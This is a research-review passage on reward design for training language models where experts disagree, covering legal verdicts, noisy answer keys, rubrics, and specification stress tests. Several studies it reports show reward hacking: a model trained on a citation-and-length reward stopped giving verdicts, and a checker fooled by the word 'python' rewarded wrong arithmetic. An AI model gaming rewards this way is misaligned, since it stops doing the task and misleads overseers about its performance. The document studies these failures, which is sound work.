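If judges disagree about the verdict, a developer might prefer to reward good legal writing instead. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried a crude version of this, using GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions about American law. The reward rose with the number of citations, legal terms and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

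The model answered 90% of 320 test questions in the required form before training and 10.9% afterwards. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, counting missing answers as wrong. After training, it was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, but that sample is too small to show whether its legal ability had changed.

Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under such a reward. The reward does not depend on the verdict, so leaving it out does not lower a model's reward. A model that sometimes gives a short answer, such as "Yes", receives less reward than one that always writes at length.

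The proof shows only that omitting the answer is as good as including one in a text of the same length. It doesn't explain why the model would prefer to omit it. The limit on response length may have been decisive. The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than the limit of 256 tokens (words or word fragments) allowed, and the answer had to come last, so many responses may have run out of space before reaching it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned habit of avoiding answers, and they trained the model only once.

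The main proposed remedy is to add a correctness term to the reward, worth +w for a right answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for none. With any positive w, adding the right answer to a given text raises its reward, so giving no answer is no longer optimal. For a short correct answer to compete with the model's long texts, w would have to be greater than about 2, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the other features, while the long texts averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training.

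### When the court itself was divided

A correctness term requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. Suppose seven judges find a violation by four votes to three, and the answer key is the vote of one judge chosen at random. A model that answers "violation" gains w four times in seven and loses w the other three, for an average of w/7. If the judges were unanimous, it would gain the full w.

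This difference can again make it better for the model not to answer. Let w be 1, and suppose that an answer takes up space that could have earned 0.2 for citations and jargon. Answering is worthwhile when the judges split five to two, because the average gain is 3/7, or 0.43. When they split four to three, the gain is only 0.14, so the model earns more by not answering. The correctness term would then fail to encourage answers in the most contested cases.

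Using the court's official decision as the answer key avoids this problem if the model can predict the decision. It is also the right key when the question is what the court held, because a four-to-three judgment binds the state just as a unanimous one does. But a model that gave the view of three dissenting judges would then get the same reward as one that plainly misread the Convention.

The developer could instead accept either answer whenever the court split. The model would still have a reason to answer, since either verdict would earn the reward w and not answering would earn nothing. But a dissent does not prove that the law leaves the case open. Dworkin would say that one side was wrong, and a single dissent from a judge from the accused state is weak evidence that the law is unsettled.

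Under GRPO, using the vote share as the reward, with 4/7 for "violation" and 3/7 for "no violation", has the same effect as using 1 and 0 if the reward contains nothing else. In a group with one answer of each kind, both pairs of rewards become advantages of +1 and −1, so the model learns which side won but not by how much. To preserve the size of the majority, the developer has to ask the model to predict it. A forecast such as "probably a violation, but expect dissents" can be checked, unlike a long text without a verdict.

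### Artificial rules with computed answers

*NormWorlds-CF* avoids divided courts by replacing real law with invented rules. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, people on an emergency rescue may, and the second rule has priority. Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue, so a program works out that she may enter. The developers then change the example. If there is no emergency, she may not enter. If neither rule has priority, the two rules conflict and the program labels the case unresolved. Adding an irrelevant fact changes nothing. The model has to report what each change did to the answer and to the reasons for it.

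The experiments show that a correct verdict may reveal little about a model's reasoning. A model trained only on verdicts got all of them right but never gave a fully correct explanation of why a wrong answer was wrong. The scoring was strict, and the model did name the wrongly used rule in 56% of cases. When the training included such explanations, 95% of the model's explanations were fully correct.

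The developers also compared three rewards on pairs of examples before and after a change. A reward for reporting every detail correctly often gave all the answers in a group the same score, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. A reward only for correctly reporting whether and how the verdict had changed raised accuracy on that task from 61% to 74%. But the model also began to report changes where there were none, and its accuracy in separating real changes from irrelevant ones fell from 79% to 70%. A reward with partial credit for the verdict, the reasons and the type of change scored well on both measures, at 75% and 78%. But in a test with a smaller model, this reward did not improve overall performance in naming the type of change in unfamiliar rule systems.

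These labels can be used to check whether a model has applied given rules consistently, including their exceptions and priorities. They can also mark a case as unresolved, which a court's verdict does not do, because a judge has to decide even when the law does not settle the question. They do not cover the choice of rules or the meaning of the words in them. For example, the program is given, as a fact, whether fetching a sick colleague counts as an "emergency rescue". In Alder and Birch's case, someone would likewise have to tell the program whether the man could "reasonably" move to the capital.

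Even plain rules need interpretation before a program can apply them. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets. Writing the rules as code moved the disagreement from officials to programmers.

Edited cases like those Kang and colleagues used to test JPO may offer a way to bring some of this consistency into real law. One judge might sentence a drug dealer to two years and another to five, but both would probably impose more if the quantity of drugs were ten times larger. A model could be rewarded for changing its sentence in the direction both judges agree on, though it would still need another source for the initial sentence.

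## Reinforcement learning with an unreliable answer key

When judges disagree, a reward based on court records sometimes goes to the answer most of them would reject. Developers who train models to write code have a similar problem, since unit tests can accept faulty programs and reject working ones. Several groups have measured how much of this error training can tolerate. The amount depends largely on whether the errors in the answer key change with each attempt or stay the same.

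### What decides the direction of learning

Two rates describe a faulty key. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that earn the reward, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that earn it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the difference between them decides what GRPO learns:

J = TPR − FPR

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which an answer key rewards correct answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. A perfect key has a J of 1. J is 0 if the key rewards correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it rewards wrong answers at a higher rate.

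Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the key rewards 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. A correct answer earns 0.8 on average, 0.3 above the mean, and a wrong one earns 0.3, 0.2 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.5, so the average advantages are +0.6 and −0.4. Single attempts often get the wrong reward, but on balance training makes correct answers more likely.

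More generally, if the model is right with probability x, a correct answer earns (1 − x) × J more than the mean reward and a wrong one earns x × J less. Improving the model changes only the size of these gaps, not their sign, so if J is positive, training keeps pushing towards the correct answer until the model always gives it. If J is zero, training favours neither answer, and if J is negative, the model learns the wrong one.

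Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", since a noisy key with a positive J slows learning without changing where the model ends up. As a rule of thumb, halving J doubles the number of steps. The result requires the model to sometimes give the correct answer at the start, because GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model produces. It also requires training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers often add such a penalty for stability. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a noisier key leaves the model closer to where it began.

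### Programming tests with deliberate errors

To test these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and reversed some test results at random, separately for each attempt. They trained for 1,410 steps, ran each setting five times, and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on the first try. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

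| J | Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model improved at every positive J and hardly changed at zero. At −0.1 it collapsed, and the collapse was surprisingly complete for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which scored zero when they exceeded the length limit and so lowered J further. Every noisy run was still behind when it stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

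The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly learning finishes, but their own late-stage formula predicts a better result for the row that did worse. The early stage explains the difference better. When a model fails most problems, a reward that few attempts receive stands out much more than one that most attempts receive. At the model's starting level, the formula gives an advantage gap more than twice as large when the key rejects good programs as when it accepts bad ones.

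### A fresh expert for every attempt

The same calculation applies to disagreement among experts. Suppose that a share p of them would grant a certain asylum claim and the rest would refuse it. Each time the model decides the claim, a freshly drawn expert gives the answer 1 if she agrees and 0 if she doesn't. If we treat the majority's answer, "grant", as the correct one, it earns the reward with probability p and a refusal earns it with probability 1 − p:

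J = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

J is 0.8 if 90% of experts would grant the claim, and 0.2 if 60% would. The table compares these two panels with a unanimous one, for a model that starts by granting half the time. The last two rows come from solving Rad and colleagues' equation for the speed of learning.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average advantage of a grant at the start | +1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
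| Relative time until the model grants 90% of the time | 1 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Relative time until it grants 99% of the time | 1 | 2.3 | 13.5 |

The delays exceed the rule of thumb because disagreement among the experts keeps the rewards varying even when the model almost always gives the same answer, and GRPO divides by that variation. But all three models are still moving toward granting the claim every time.

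The split among experts disappears in training because always giving the majority answer yields the highest average reward. If a share p of experts would grant, a model that grants with probability x has an average reward of xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). With p at 0.6, always granting yields 0.60, while granting 60% of the time, as the experts do, yields 0.52. Training therefore pushes the model towards always granting, and a developer looking at the finished model couldn't tell a 90–10 question from a 60–40 one. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would keep it from always granting, but how often it granted would then depend on the strength of the penalty and on the starting model as well as on p, so that frequency couldn't be read as a vote share.

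Drawing one expert to score a whole group of the model's attempts has the same average effect. If the expert belongs to the minority, every advantage changes sign, so the average advantage is 2p − 1 times what the majority would have given. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this kind of error by reversing the test results of whole groups, choosing at random again each time training returned to a problem. An eight-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point with up to 20% of groups reversed and about two points with 30%. At 40%, which corresponds to our 60–40 split, its performance fell substantially.

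Reversing individual attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, against 0.900 without errors. Each figure comes from only two to six runs, but the result makes sense. Separate errors scramble the comparison within a group, while a shared error reverses it, and a later visit can undo that damage. A developer with several experts should probably have one of them score the whole group.

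Real people's answers also slow learning in this way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses film requests on Reddit, which draw different suggestions from about five people on average. The standard method rewards a model's list of films for matching one person's reply. Which person was chosen accounted for 85% of the variation in the advantages. When each list was scored against everyone's suggestions together, the model reached the same quality in 25% to 53% of the training steps. With much longer training, the two methods ended close together.

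Pooling works for films because a list can contain many good suggestions. When experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, accepting any expert's answer would mean accepting both yes and no. A developer who knows the panel's votes and wants the majority answer can use that answer as the key and avoid the delay.

### A label recorded once

A court record is different because the verdict is drawn only once. With probability 1 − p, the recorded verdict is the minority view, and every attempt at that case is scored against it, so J for that case is −1 relative to the majority answer. If p is 0.6 and a developer has 100 such cases, about 60 push the model towards the majority answer at full strength and 40 push it the other way. The average J is still 0.2, but repeating a case no longer corrects its label.

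Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, measured this difference using pictures that many people had labelled. They trained a model on one randomly chosen person's label per picture and varied how often they drew a new one. The model's error (loss) in predicting the spread of human labels was 0.503 when they drew a new label on every pass through the data, 0.546 when they kept each label for five passes, and 0.669 when they kept it for 50. This was ordinary supervised training, which rewards stated probabilities, so fresh labels taught the model how people's labels were divided. A reward for matching one expert teaches the majority answer instead. In both kinds of training, reusing a label keeps pushing the model toward the same answer.

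Consistent errors can harm reinforcement learning too. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower than one trained on correct answers. They also checked 600 database questions with human-written solutions and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5% to 12% less accurate. Methods that correct for random errors didn't help with the wrong mathematics answers, because those errors depended on the question.

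### When similar cases correct one another

If 100 files raise the same issue and the model detects no relevant difference between them, it will tend to learn one answer for all of them. With 60 recorded grants and 40 refusals, granting earns more reward, so the model learns the majority answer, as it would with fresh experts. But each file also has its own names, dates and places, and given enough passes the model can learn which verdict goes with which file.

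In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave half of the mathematics training problems wrong answer keys. At first the model improved equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, because what it learned from the correctly labelled ones carried over to the rest. Later it fell behind on the mislabelled problems.

The proof gives a limit on the share of wrong labels. Below it, the right answer keeps gaining probability, provided the model leaned towards that answer at the start. The limit is one-third if what the model learns from one case carries over to others at half strength and right and wrong labels produce equally large updates. A 90–10 split among experts would leave 10% minority labels, well within the limit. A 60–40 split would leave 40%, which exceeds it, and the model could then learn the minority verdict in the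 cases where that verdict was recorded.

Errors in the answer key are also more likely to be rewarded on yes-or-no questions than in mathematics. A wrong key in mathematics is often a number the model never produces, so all of its attempts earn zero and it learns nothing from the problem. But any model can easily answer "refuse", so when that is the wrong key, at least one attempt will almost always match it and earn a reward.

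Yang, Zhu and colleagues repair labels by replacing the given answer with the model's own most common answer once that answer is stable and becoming more frequent. When half of the given answers were wrong, this raised average accuracy on mathematics tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method would be risky in law because it could replace a dissenting judge's decision with the model's opinion just because the model had become more confident.

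Models differ a good deal in how much they memorise. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct keys with each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. Llama's training reward in mathematics looked nearly the same at every error rate, because the models fitted wrong keys almost as easily as right ones. A developer therefore could not tell from a rising reward whether a model was memorising verdicts.

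A model can memorise mistakes without applying them to new cases. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models memorised false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 and still added unfamiliar numbers correctly. They learned the general rule first and the errors later. If a model trained on legal questions learned in the same order, stopping training early might keep the rule and avoid the errors, but arithmetic has a much clearer rule than law does.

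More cases also can't make up for too few judges. Suppose 60% of qualified judges would grant claims of a certain kind, and each judge always decides them the same way. If three randomly chosen judges share the caseload equally, the chance that at least two would refuse is 35%. Most of the labels would then be refusals, whether the developer had 300 cases or 300,000. Even with 27 judges, as in the New York asylum sample, the chance of a refusing majority is about 14%.

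A mistake that most judges share is worse. If 60% of them misread a statute in the same way, the right answer earns the reward only 40% of the time, and J measured against the right answer is −0.2. Using new experts or larger panels would then only reinforce the mistake in the model.

### Faulty tests that never change

Some persistent errors do surprisingly little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a public set of programming problems with about three tests each. These tests accept the same faulty programs every time. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. One group of models trained with the original tests and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, including the 250 problems and 400 training steps.

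The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger test set, but models trained with them did only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points. Zhang judged 47.57% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set to be actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set or its time limits. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow during training, and the models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs before training began. Two other model families gave similar results, but all the models were small, and Zhang makes no claim about longer training.

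Court records are probably more harmful than these tests because a minority verdict always rejects the majority answer. A weak test accepts some bad programs, but it usually accepts the good ones too, so it rarely scores a bad program above a good one.

Zhang's method of finding the errors would still be useful in law. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per problem and checked them against both test sets. The results predicted fairly well where the false rewards would later occur (rank correlation 0.80). A developer using court records could ask several judges to decide a sample of the files again, to learn which kinds of case have unreliable labels before rewarding a model for matching them.

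In their review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mainly slow training. Errors that a model can't exploit lower its accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The most dangerous errors are ones a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment they review, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The kind of error explains why Plesner and colleagues found an imperfect key good enough while Zhu and Kang found wrong labels destructive, since the first study redrew its errors and the second kept the same ones.

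The evidence from the 58 studies is narrow, because 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. J also doesn't predict every outcome. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4.

### When neither answer is the true one

All of these results assume that one answer is correct, because the two rates behind J can't be calculated otherwise. Alder and Birch may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the man could "reasonably" move to the capital. If the law leaves that open and 60% of officers would grant the claim, the developer decides whether to treat the other 40% as noise. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about rewards in general. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as a success or an error depending on what the developer meant to reward.

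In an open case, the model should also learn that 40% of officers would not grant. Rewarding it for matching freshly drawn officers would teach it to always grant, and that information would be lost. The loss would not show in its score, because always granting matches 60% of the officers, the highest accuracy possible for that case.

Accepting every lawful answer doesn't preserve the split either. Suppose the law permits a fine or community service for an offence but not prison, and a model starts by choosing a fine 50% of the time, community service 30% and prison 20%. A reward that accepts both lawful sentences teaches it to avoid prison. But according to Rad and colleagues' equations, when several answers earn the full reward, the model gradually shifts towards the one it favoured at the start. It would eventually always impose a fine, because of a preference it had before it saw any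 of the judges' decisions. To preserve both options, the developer would have to ask the model to forecast the judges' choices, as with the European court's split votes.

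## Rubrics and written principles used as scoring rules

An expert's verdict doesn't include the reasons for it. Developers who want more than a verdict increasingly ask experts to write down what a good answer should contain, then reward a model for meeting those criteria. Alder and Birch may disagree about whether to grant an asylum claim and still agree about whether a decision discusses the doctor's letter. Written criteria therefore settle some disagreements, but others reappear when people apply the criteria or stay hidden in the choice of criteria.

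### A checklist for every question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own checklist, or rubric. A language model acts as the grader and marks each item as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the item's weight. If the only item is "matches the answer key", this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

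One of their medical questions concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but recommends giving only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too fast is risky. A model turned this answer into seven items. The table applies the researchers' standard weights to three invented answers:

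| Item | Weight | 150 mEq, fully explained | 300 mEq, fully explained | "150 mEq" and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the test result | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
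| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.81** | **0.19** |

Suppose some doctors would defend 300 mEq. Their answer still earns 81% of the reward, but GRPO compares answers to the same question with each other. Once the model reliably meets the other six items, its answers differ only in the dose. In a group split evenly between 150 and 300, the advantages are then +1 for 150 and −1 for 300, as they would be if the rubric checked only for 150.

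Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model with seven billion parameters. In their best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up scores for each item. Compared with a model trained on 1-to-10 scores given without a rubric, the resulting model showed relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and up to 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The same small model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers during training and in the HealthBench test, so part of the medical gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result.

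The researchers also compared three kinds of rubrics, using 1,000 HealthBench questions. Training with physician-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics a model wrote from reference answers and 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without them. Expert judgment thus enters the model-written rubrics through the reference answer, and someone has already settled any dispute about the dose before the model writes the rubric.

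Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a solution even when its final answer is right.

### Physicians marking the same items

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, with rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of these physicians also marked whether responses met specific criteria, which makes it possible to measure how much they agree once the criteria are fixed.

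*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, given by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Two physicians usually marked each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all marks were "met", chance agreement would be about 65%, which gives a kappa of a little under 0.4. HealthBench's developers reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, probably on a measure that gives the rarer "not met" marks the same total weight as the "met" marks. Their model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

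Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explained 2.4% of the variation in their marks, far less than the 21% among the sentencing judges interviewed in 1979. Subtracting each physician's average mark would therefore remove very little of the disagreement.

The wording of the criteria also seemed to matter little. Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Even these small shares can reflect sizable differences between criteria, because a yes-or-no outcome varies a lot from case to case. A share of 3.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points between criteria, so physicians might disagree in 15% of cases on one criterion and 31% on another. Rewriting the worst criteria could help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

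Disagreement was more closely tied to missing information. The disagreement rate was 28.0% when a separate group of physicians had judged that a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. It was 13.2% when they saw no uncertainty and 13.4% when they thought medicine had no clear answer. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit when medicine has no clear answer. The human-rights lawyers, who had to guess which part of "Article 6" was at issue, also had more trouble with incomplete questions than with hard ones.

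Even so, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent, but none of them marked the same case twice. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

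An expert can also read two answers and pick the better one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with rubrics. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and chose 30 tasks from commercial legal work, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. They told a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task, so they could check both methods against the intended order. For any one task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the answers in pairs.

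The lawyers who compared answers preferred the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50%. Comparing answers was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes versus 4.7 for rubric scoring.

The gap looks much larger in the paper's main result, a rank correlation with the intended order of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, because this measure pools many lawyers. About 17 of them compared each pair of quality levels in each task. If each independently has a 67% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54% chance. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per task should expect the smaller gap, between 67% and 54%.

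The rubrics did poorly partly because their items often didn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. When answers of different quality were compared item by item, both got the same points about three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that different rubrics might do better.

A more serious problem for the comparisons is that the better answers were usually longer. The researchers had lawyers judge 300 further pairs in which the weaker answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If the same share applied to the overall figure, then without the effect of length the lawyers would have chosen the better answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubrics did. Length can be part of quality, since a careful legal memo covers more exceptions. But a model trained on these preferences might learn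 to write longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing useful.

The lawyers also disagreed with one another. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others in 66.2% of cases, although they generally saw different versions of the answers, which may have lowered the figure. The lawyers had to pick one answer even if they were indifferent, so their choices can't record that two answers were equally good. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when they compared values, and many did so most of the time. People may be more decisive than these models.

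*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of economically valuable tasks, also uses comparisons by industry experts. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks and an automated grader. Here too, there is a limit to how accurately a grader can match one expert's choices.

### What experts can put into words

Rubrics depend on experts being able to say what they are looking for. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert, first using only a description of the expert's professional background, then adding the expert's own account of how to assign scores.

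The added criteria made the model worse at imitating seven of the nine experts. In the most extreme case, the share of scores that it predicted exactly fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. That share rose for one of the remaining two experts and didn't change for the other.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't articulate. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Alternatively, the editing technique may work poorly with long descriptions, since it came from work on changing individual facts in a model. A stronger model, or a person, might have used the same criteria well.

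*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how much of a single expert's judgment a written rubric loses, with no disagreement involved. The experiment used a strong model as the expert and trained a weaker model to write short stories. A weak grader supplied the rewards, using rubrics distilled from the expert's comments. This achieved at most 35% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores. After that, the stories kept earning high rewards from the grader, but the expert's opinion of them stopped improving. Revising the rubric more than once helped little. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full written assessments achieved about 80% of the improvement, though it required more of these assessments.

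### Matching a reference and choosing it

Some papers on rewards report much higher agreement than these because they measure something different, such as whether an answer matches a reference. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended RLVR to exam questions in 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics. Each question has an expert's reference answer, and a grader model decides whether the trained model's answer matches it. Two large models agreed almost perfectly on these decisions (kappa above 0.81), and both agreed strongly with people who checked 500 of them.

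This is useful for questions with an accepted answer. A model trained with such a grader reached 31.2% accuracy on the exam questions, compared with 24.2% for one trained with a program that accepted only exact matches. But the kappa measures only whether graders agree that an answer matches the reference, not whether another expert would have written a different reference.

Alder and Birch decided the same 100 files, and their kappa was only 0.11. If Alder's decisions were the references, any two competent graders would agree on whether an answer matched them, so the graders' kappa would be close to 1. Using Birch's decisions instead would change 16 of the references, but the graders' kappa would be just as high.

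The rewards in this method can also be fractions. If the grader gives a 60% probability that an answer matches the reference, the reward is 0.6. This reflects the grader's uncertainty about whether the two texts mean the same thing, not the share of experts who support the answer.

### Principles that conflict

Instead of a rubric for each question, a developer can write general principles that apply to every conversation, such as "be helpful" and "refer people to experts". Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how much such principles leave to the discretion of the people who label the data in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. Suppose a user has a minor ailment and the two replies are "take an aspirin" and "see a doctor". The first is more helpful and the second refers the user to an expert, so the principles conflict. In other cases, every relevant principle favours the same reply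 (consensus) or none favours either (indifference). Under conflict or indifference, the labeller has to use their own judgment.

The researchers applied 21 principles to two public datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of replies. GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. Even when the principles agreed on a reply, people had chosen the other reply 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the second.

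Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that written principles can differ a good deal from those enforced in practice. Both descriptions seem too harsh. The researchers borrowed the 21 principles from another project, so the labellers had no such text to misread, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle such as "reject cruelty" itself involves some discretion. Still, the figures show that a developer can't assume existing labels follow a set of principles just because the principles sound uncontroversial.

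When principles conflicted, the labellers' choices also showed which ones they put first. Reward models trained on those choices learned roughly the same priorities, ordering 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the labellers. The language models trained with those reward models ordered 44% to 71% of the pairs differently, and training had hardly changed that share. However, the language models' figures come from asking them which of two replies was better, and a model's own replies might follow the labellers' priorities more closely than its judgments of other replies do.

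### Stress-testing a specification

OpenAI's model specification is a much longer document, with both general principles and detailed rules for how its models should respond. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for requests on which documents like this give unclear guidance. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that set the two values against each other, then wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

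Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each of a request's two values, another model described seven ways of answering, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and scored each answer by matching it to one of these descriptions. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, using whichever value divided them more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 and the other six score 2. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

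To see whether disagreement pointed to flaws in the specification, the study looked at five OpenAI models. Three grader models from different companies read the specification and judged whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most graders considered it either non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, compared with 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

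If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow a good answer. For example, one user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another the market, and both failed because the specification requires an objective point of view. But hard requests could make models disagree and make mistakes even under a perfectly consistent specification. And for about 90% of the most divisive requests, at least one model's answer passed. Disagreement among models is therefore an easy way to find rules that need checking, but weaker evidence that the rules contradict each other.

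The graders often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. Each pair of graders agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer listed many other topics and included no false statements. o3 graded it as compliant, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked it as inaccurate for leaving out two well-established theories. Claude was more lenient than Gemini on a request to retell a great-grandmother's Holocaust testimony in slang and emojis. It would have allowed the request, while Gemini graded the model's refusal as correct. A developer who used one of these graders as the reward would be training on that grader's interpretation of the specification,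 and could not tell from the specification's text which interpretation that was.

### Finer rules, precedents and senior reviewers

The most obvious fix is to write more specific rules. If the specification said a science curriculum must cover evolution, the graders would probably agree about that answer. But Buyl and colleagues point out that narrower principles tend to conflict less while leaving more cases uncovered. Adding principles for those cases brings back conflicts. The trade-off isn't always inevitable, and the food inspectors' discussions show that consistency can increase alongside guidance on confusing rules.

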